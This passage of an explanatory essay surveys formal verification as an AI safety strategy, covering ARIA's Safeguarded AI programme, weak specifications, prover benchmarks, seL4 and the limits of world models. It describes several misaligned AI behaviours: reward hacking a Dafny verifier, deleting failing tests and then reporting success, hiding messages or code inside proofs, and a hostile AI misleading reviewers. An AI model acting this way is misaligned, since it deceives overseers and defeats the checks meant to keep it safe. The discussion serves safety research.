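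Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, and he became its technical adviser. The second thesis, which Ammann wrote, appeared in *Safeguarded AI* in May. It says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely, and it redirects the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software, hardware designs and control systems together with proofs about them. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because AI is making attacks easier. By early December, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break into each system. The attackers are useful because they may find a route that the proof's assumptions left out.

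This safety strategy differs from the one in the first thesis. Dalrymple wanted to restrict what powerful AI could do, which required the cooperation of everyone who had it. Ammann's programme would make computers and infrastructure harder to attack, and it can help even if AI developers ignore it. But verifying a firewall written by an AI doesn't control what that AI does on other tasks.

### Auditing specifications and assumptions

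As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". This has already happened in Lean mathematics. In Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, people need to read the definitions rather than the proof.

Ammann wants tools that help people do this kind of reading. The tools would search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to a human reviewer. Experts could move between ordinary language, diagrams and formal code, trace who made a choice and why, and revise a specification as they learn more. Other tools would direct people's attention to the decisions that most need it, so that a small team could supervise a much larger number of AI agents.

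Displaying examples could be surprisingly effective. A reviewer who saw that Karazoupis's faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture allowed 3 + 3 as a solution for 20 would have spotted the mistake immediately. A simulation of the power grid with the controller doing nothing would show why that is a poor baseline. A missing assumption, such as a type of fault that nobody put in the model, is harder to find because nothing in the examples would look wrong.

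Some choices in a specification are political. Whether one in 10,000 is an acceptable risk depends on who bears it, and Ammann is funding social scientists to work out how the people affected could decide. A regulator who receives a proof also needs evidence that the proof applies to the version of the system in use, much as readers of OpenAI's mathematics papers needed to know which theorem Lean had checked.

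Ammann leaves open how much this depends on the AI being aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The programme assumes that AI can help without anyone having to trust it blindly, but Ammann writes that how much it can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances and whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

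The original idea of extracting safe work from an untrusted AI has a serious gap. A sound checker stops the AI from passing off a false proof, but under Ammann's plan AI also helps write the models and specifications and helps people review them. A hostile AI could leave a rare fault out of the grid model and then show the reviewers many reassuring examples. An honest but careless AI could leave out the same fault by mistake.

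### Why Dalrymple changed his mind

Dalrymple now works on a different approach, which he calls "alignment with awakening". He explained the change in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, and much of his reasoning concerned politics and timing. His work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that countries would agree to use AI safely. He no longer believes they will, partly because China is reportedly trying to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, which gives its rivals less reason to expect a slowdown to hold. He had also estimated in 2022 that the research would take five to ten years, and he said it would have had to be ready already to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence.

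He still considers the original plan technically feasible. If the world did agree to pause, he would keep a superintelligence in a sealed system and give it only problems with a single correct answer. For example, an AI designing a protective mask might get a ranked list of some fifty criteria, enough to leave only one best design. It would then have to prove that its answer was that design. It could refuse to answer, but it could not hide anything harmful in the answer. Dalrymple guesses that tasks of this kind generate between 5% and 12% of GDP.

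He also changed his view because newer AI models seem to him to be getting wiser, by which he means better at perceiving moral truths. He now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. His evidence is mostly his own conversations with the models, and he concedes that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else. He also cites research in which training a model to write insecure code led it to praise Hitler. He takes this as a sign that models have a general direction between good and evil, and that good training in one area could improve the rest. The research shows that traits can spread, but not that good ones will survive in far more capable models.

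Dalrymple expects some rogue AIs and many aligned ones, and he thinks the aligned ones can form a coalition if they can prove things to each other. One agent could give another a piece of software with a proof that it does only what it should, so neither would have to rely on the other's claims about it. The proof would not show that the agent that wrote it was aligned, so the coalition would still need some other way to choose its members.

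A coalition could also limit the harm from occasional failures. Dalrymple argues that if each of 20 AIs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying the group on a given day, a majority will never do so together. This holds if they fail independently, but 20 copies of one model might all fail in the same situation, just as lean4lean inherited a bug from the kernel its author had copied. Dalrymple recommends using AIs with different instructions and preferably different underlying models.

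He has become more critical of training models with automatic verification as the reward, a technique behind AI provers. He now urges companies not to use it, because it may teach models to deceive. This objection is weaker for Lean than for ordinary coding, by his own 2025 argument about trusted kernels.

### What AI provers could contribute

Ammann's thesis does not mention Axiom, and the company's overlap with the programme is technical. Axiom would be most useful to the programme for finding proofs. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal verification was very burdensome even for simple software because it required scarce specialists, and they hoped AI would take over the work. They sketched a system in which one model translates the mathematical literature into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and each success helps train both. Axiom's combination of autoformalization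 and proving is close to that design.

ARIA's programme is developing Kolm, a shared database that checks proofs while many AI agents work on them. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that Kolm should eventually be able to import proofs that Lean's kernel has accepted. Lean would then become part of Kolm's trusted base, so a soundness bug in Lean could also affect Kolm.

But a proof about a power grid requires a world model and a specification as well as a good prover. ARIA's *Funded projects* explains that a certificate in the programme has to show that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. ARIA has been paying researchers to develop the mathematical languages for stating such claims, but Dalrymple expected useful tools for world modelling only at the end of 2027. Autoformalization might help engineers draft models and specifications, but Axiom has demonstrated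 it on mathematics with established definitions, and no textbook defines what counts as an acceptable blackout.

Dalrymple and colleagues also thought a prover would be safer if it knew only mathematics and computer science and could only add to a library of formal facts, because knowing little about the outside world would give it less scope to seek power. The field has not kept to that restriction. Claude, which produced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general-purpose model, and Hong's stated goal for Axiom is superintelligence.

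Even a prover in a sealed system would not automatically meet Dalrymple's standard of a single possible answer. A theorem can have infinitely many valid proofs, so a hostile AI could hide a message or malicious code in a proof millions of lines long. The operators could have the kernel check the proof inside the sealed system, then release only the verdict and delete the rest. But they could not recheck the proof if someone later found a bug in the kernel.

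## Verification outside mathematics: software, physical systems and AI behaviour

Computer programs are the easiest things to verify outside mathematics, because a programming language has exact rules that a proof can often use as its whole world model. Somebody still has to write the specification, which is easy to get wrong even for a program that sorts a list of numbers.

### Specifications that are too easy

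Suppose the specification is that the output must be in increasing order. This Lean program satisfies it:

```lean
def badSort (_xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (badSort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function `badSort` ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that no number in the output is larger than a later one, which is trivially true of an empty list.

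The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If it instead required only that the output have the right length, a program could return all zeros, and if it only ruled out new numbers, the empty list would pass again. The full specification allows exactly one output for each input, but it doesn't limit the running time. A program could try every ordering until it found the right one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

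Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements. The correct version requires an item to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

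An automated check found this gap. It changes the known answer to a test and determines whether the specification rejects the changed answer. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct answer is [2, 3], so a good specification should reject an empty list.

Such a check depends on knowing the right answer, and sometimes only the user knows it. For example, a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. Lahiri describes a tool called TiCoder that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and has the user choose the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it supports ARIA's plan to show reviewers concrete examples.

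A weak specification does more damage when a model trains on it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the verifier of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. The model's score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan read a sample of the programs and found that some did not solve the task. In a problem about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned 0. Other specifications contained a function that computed the answer, and the model wrote programs that called it.

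The verifier had worked correctly, and the model had not written the specifications. Setting specifications in advance therefore isn't enough to prevent reward hacking if they are weak. Tan used another AI to rate a larger collection of tasks and kept 1,149 of 2,334. On these, the original training method ended with a score of 9.7%, while a larger model with up to four attempts at each task reached 31.1%.

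Larger programs can be much harder to specify than list functions. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon Web Services' work on automated reasoning, told Madrona that working out what should be true is "surprisingly hard". For example, before his tools can check a chatbot's answers about American family leave law, somebody has to translate the law into logic. *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (Metz, 2026) quotes Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, who doubts that people can always specify what makes code correct. Social media services are hard to specify because they have to cope with the behaviour of millions of users.

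### Axiom's results on code and circuits

Axiom's main evidence that its mathematical prover also works on software is its score on the Verina benchmark. Ye et al. collected 189 programming tasks in Lean for *VERINA*, each with a description, a reference program, a formal specification and tests. With one attempt at each task, the best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and sound, complete specifications for 52.3%, but found proofs for only 4.9%. Hong told Latent Space that Axiom had scored 187 out of 189 on the proof part. Axiom had not officially reported the result at the time, so it rests on her account.

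Harmonic, a rival company, reports a different kind of score on the same benchmark. *Aristotle Learns to Code* counts 183 tasks as resolved, because Harmonic's system proved that 160 of the programs met their specifications and that 23 did not. One of the 23 was meant to find the most frequent numbers in a list. Harmonic attributes the failure to the specification, which handles ties incorrectly. The disproof is useful because it shows the developers that something needs fixing.

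If 23 of the original programs fail their specifications, no sound prover can prove 187 of them correct. Axiom's system may have written its own programs, or the company may have used a corrected benchmark or counted disproofs as successes. The two companies' scores are therefore not directly comparable. The benchmark also supplies the specifications, so neither score measures how well a system writes them.

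Hong also sees a market in computer chips, where she says verification takes three to four times as long as design and three to four times as many people. Small circuits often have clear specifications, such as that a multiplier must return the product of its inputs, but the number of possible cases makes them hard to verify. A 64-bit counter has about 18 quintillion possible values, and Hong says engineers often have to shrink such counters by hand before the standard tools can handle them. A proof by induction can avoid this by showing that a property holds at the start and still holds after every clock cycle, much as the power-grid proof covered every later second.

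Hong told Madrona that Axiom's prover had verified a circuit that a standard checker could not. She added that the circuit was a small local part of a chip, not "an entire gigantic chip". The proof took only hundreds of lines, fewer than most of Axiom's Putnam solutions. The result is promising, but she named neither the circuit nor the property proved, and all the papers Axiom Math has listed since September are about mathematics.

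*CircuitProver* (2026), a separate project, argues that mathematical provers lack methods needed for circuits, such as ways to handle numbers with a fixed number of bits. Its AI agents first translate a hardware design into Lean and then prove theorems about the translation. If the translation is wrong, the theorem is about a different circuit. Even a perfect translation describes only the chip's digital logic, so the proof doesn't cover overheating or manufacturing defects.

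### A fault outside the proof

Verified code can also fail because of the software it runs on. Ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the new version, lean-zip. The main theorem, shown in Lean's June presentation, is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided that the data fits within a chosen size limit. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so it is reassuring that the agents also proved results about the compression format and that their code passed zlib's tests.

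kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know that the code was verified, and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs. After more than 105 million runs it had found no memory faults in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

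The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24 bytes of memory. It calculated this sum as a 64-bit number, which returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result was 23. The program would then try to read a practically unlimited amount of data into a 23-byte space, which can overwrite other memory. A malicious ZIP file of just 156 bytes could trigger this. The proofs about compression were still valid, but they assumed a correct runtime.

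The other bug was in the unverified code that opens ZIP archives. This code accepted whatever file size the archive declared, so a tiny file with an enormous declared size made the program run out of memory and crash.

The faults were all outside the part with proofs, which is good evidence for verification and gives developers a reason to extend proofs to more of the software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Compiled code is what the processor runs, so these proofs don't depend on the compiler that produced it. They are narrower than proofs of correctness, because a secure program can still compute the wrong answer.

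### What a verified helicopter withstood

Before AI made such proofs easy to produce, the US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software on real vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017, and its vehicles included Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2015 a team of professional hackers got access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and had six weeks to take over the rest. They failed to break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

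The design relied on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to Lean's kernel.) Its developers had proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires, which took about 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops one program from interfering with another. The specification suited the problem because engineers only had to confine the hackers to the compromised part, without predicting what they would do there.

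seL4's proofs assume that the processor works as its designers describe, and they cover neither the code that starts the machine nor information leaks through timing. Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks published in 2018, use such timing effects in ordinary processors to read secret data, so they fell outside the proofs and did not contradict them.

The proofs also did not cover flight itself. Software that keeps out every intruder can still crash a helicopter if a sensor gives a false reading or the wind is stronger than the designers expected. Ruling out such crashes requires a world model of the aircraft and its surroundings.

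### When the world model is wrong

Suppose engineers prove that, under their model, a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in a year. They also think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, in which case the yearly risk is 1%. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in 10,000. Some 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. All the numbers are invented, but they show where further effort would help:

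| Change | Proved risk | Chance of an important omission | Risk if there is one | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| A proof of a limit 1,000 times lower | 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| A more cautious model | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Monitoring with a backup | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1% | About 1 in 90,000 |

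A better prover contributes almost nothing here, and engineers who had overlooked something would probably also underestimate the chance that they had.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes the strongest case against relying on world models. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect data on starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about an AI acting in the real world. Engineers have known of these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss them.

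In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries and AI that is much better at mathematics within a decade. His prediction about mathematics has come true, but this doesn't weaken Dickson's case, which doesn't depend on proofs being hard to find. Even if an AI can prove any true theorem about a model, somebody still has to measure the world and find out what the model leaves out.

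Dalrymple and colleagues have better answers for systems with a narrow job. A guarantee requires only limits that the real system stays within, not complete rules. In the invented grid example, cautious engineers could allow from the start for the 0.1 hertz disturbance that two failed power stations cause. They would then need a controller that cuts any deviation to 60% of its size each second instead of 80%, because 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25. This extra safety would probably require more reserve power. If the assumptions are so cautious that no controller can meet them, the AI can't produce a certificate and the grid keeps its existing controls.

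Monitoring a system and keeping a backup ready also helps, if the warning comes early enough. A grid operator measures frequency continuously and may be able to disconnect some customers before equipment fails. But an AI that designs a dangerous virus may cause harm that nobody notices until it is too late to reverse.

Dickson's objection is most convincing in biology. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, some verification proposals would need models that are about a thousand years of progress in microbiology away. The talk points out that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. A cautious rule that forbids every molecule without a proof of safety would not help much, because it would forbid almost every new medicine.

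### Proving things about an AI's behaviour

Developers cannot yet write even the specification for an AI that talks to people and acts on their behalf. Suppose a developer wants to prove that an AI never deceives its users, and specifies that everything it writes must be true. This rule is too strict because it bans fiction and honest mistakes, but it is also too loose because a coding agent could delete the tests that failed and then truthfully report that all remaining tests pass. A better definition would refer to what the AI believes, what it intends and what the user is likely to conclude, but nobody knows how to state these precisely for a neural network. An AI that never answered would also satisfy any such rule, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting.

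A ban on causing harm has a similar problem. A surgeon harms a patient to help them, and an ambulance driver puts other road users at some risk. Any formal rule would have to specify whose harm counts, over what period and compared with what alternative. People disagree about these questions, so a proof would show only that the AI followed one side's answers.

Even a precise property, such as never revealing a particular password, is extremely hard to prove for a large network. If a model reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A proof about a sorting program can cover infinitely many inputs because the program repeats a few simple steps that someone designed to work together. A trained network has billions of numerical parameters that nobody chose individually, and its behaviour need not follow any simple pattern. In one common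 design, each unit of the network is either on or off, so 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, each with its own formula for the output. Researchers have proved useful properties of networks with a few hundred units, including some for avoiding aircraft collisions, but the largest language models are far larger.

Checking the output avoids this problem. A filter with a few lines of code can block any message that contains the password, and a proof about the filter holds whatever the network does. But the network could still write the password backwards. Blocking every hint would require specifying what counts as a hint, which brings back the difficulty.

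*Agents as Software* (2026) tries to make more of an agent's behaviour checkable in this way. It describes today's agents as only partially specified and proposes formal languages for stating what they should do, along with automatic checks of their prompts, plans and tools before deployment. Rules about actions are the most promising. A verified program between an agent and a bank could refuse any payment over £100 that lacks a person's approval, much as seL4 confined the hackers on Little Bird. The program would not stop the agent from persuading the person to approve a bad payment. *Agents as Software* also considers properties stated in ordinary language, but if another AI has to judge whether they hold, that AI becomes part of the trusted base.

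In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposes avoiding the problem by not deploying the network at all. Developers would instead use powerful networks to discover algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs, which he calls "vericoding". A person writes the specification, the AI writes the program and the proof, and a proof checker that could be as short as 300 lines of Python confirms the result. Tegmark compares the network to a brilliant researcher who invents a way to fly a rocket to the space station. Engineers would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls.

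Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI succeeded at 82% of vericoding tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are now out of date, and Claude's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that finding proofs will not be the main obstacle. A bigger uncertainty is how much of a network's ability can be turned into a program that people can specify. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, because people can write down some of what they know and cats can't write down any. The analogy rests on two cases, and it concerns what an AI can write down, whereas vericoding depends on what people can specify.

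*Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because a company that used only verified tools could not compete with one that deployed general AI. ARIA reached a similar judgement about companies' incentives when it changed its programme. Even if the whole world agreed to use only verified programs, people would have to give up many current uses of AI, because nobody has written the kind of precise specification for tasks such as good teaching that a rocket's guidance system can have.
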